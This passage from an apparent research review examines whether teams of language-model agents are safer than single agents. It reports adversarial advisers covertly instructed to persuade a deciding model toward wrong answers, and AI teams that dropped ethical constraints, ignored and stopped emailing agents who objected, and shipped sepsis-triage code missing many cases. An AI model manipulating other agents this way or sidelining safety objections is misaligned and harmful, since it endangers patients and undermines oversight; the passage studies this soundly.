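Components can also steer a composite by persuasion. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one language model answered questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had covert instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. Longer arguments did more damage, and more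 capable adversaries generally did too. Most of the tests used small or older models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

These results partly support Drexler, because honest advisers usually protected the decision while they were in the majority. But that protection may fail if the advisers are copies of one model and share a hidden flaw.

### Teams compared with single agents

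A system can also do harm without pursuing any goal consistently. An agent whose errors vary from run to run, like the models Hägele and colleagues tested, might delete a database on one run in ten. A composite can do harm because each component handles only its own part.

Evidence on how teams of models behave is recent. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) found that few studies had examined value alignment in systems of several language models. Two 2026 papers that share several authors compare teams with single agents running on the same model.

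*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used twelve tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, the agents wrote a consulting proposal, for example on how a regional bank could increase its profits. In the other two, they wrote software that recommended news articles or decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ethics score for a proposal measured how well it followed Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The score for software measured how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

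The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1, for two Claude models.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more consulting requests than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. For Opus 4.1, this difference in refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in consulting ethics scores. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents.

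Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and tended to leave out ethical constraints that a single agent would have kept in view. When some agents raised concerns, others ignored them and then stopped emailing the agents who had objected, so one agent's refusal did not act as a veto. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and connections, and found that these features had little effect on the scores.

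The Opus 4.1 teams failed in a consistent direction, giving up ethics for business results. In that respect they behaved more like a single-minded optimizer than the single agent did. This gap between teams and single agents did not appear in every model. It nearly disappeared for Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini was less effective in teams because it struggled with instructions such as the required email format.

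Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the software tasks to newer models in teams of one manager and eight programmers. For sepsis, the instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, a program had to treat at least 27 people, so the average was at least $1,445.

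Each model attempted the task about 30 times alone and about 30 times in a team. The share of sepsis cases caught by Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, was about 59 percentage points lower in teams than alone. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17. Testing a model alone therefore does not show how it will behave in a team, and a team's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another.

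In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher on safety than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance. They conclude that the main cause was *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. This evidence is weakened because the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

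The experiment also tested a version of Drexler's checks by giving some teams a reviewer who could veto any piece of work. Neither ordinary review nor safety-focused review reliably closed the gap. But these reviewers cooperated with their teams, whereas Drexler has in mind competing critics, more like the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for persuading the judge. Neither paper measured whether a team's choices were coherent, and the agents in each team shared a goal. The results therefore show that dividing work among individually well-behaved agents can make a system less safe, but they do not isolate the effect of incoherence.

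The most reliable remedy made the teams more unified. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of overall safety, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and within a few points of it on the news task, except for Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind on the news task. In consulting teams of Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise the ethics score above a single agent's.

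A lead with this much authority is close to being a dictator, in Arrow's sense, on safety questions. That worked here because the models behaved relatively well when they were responsible for the whole system. If the lead had an unwanted goal, the team would lose much of the protection Drexler hopes to get from separate parts.
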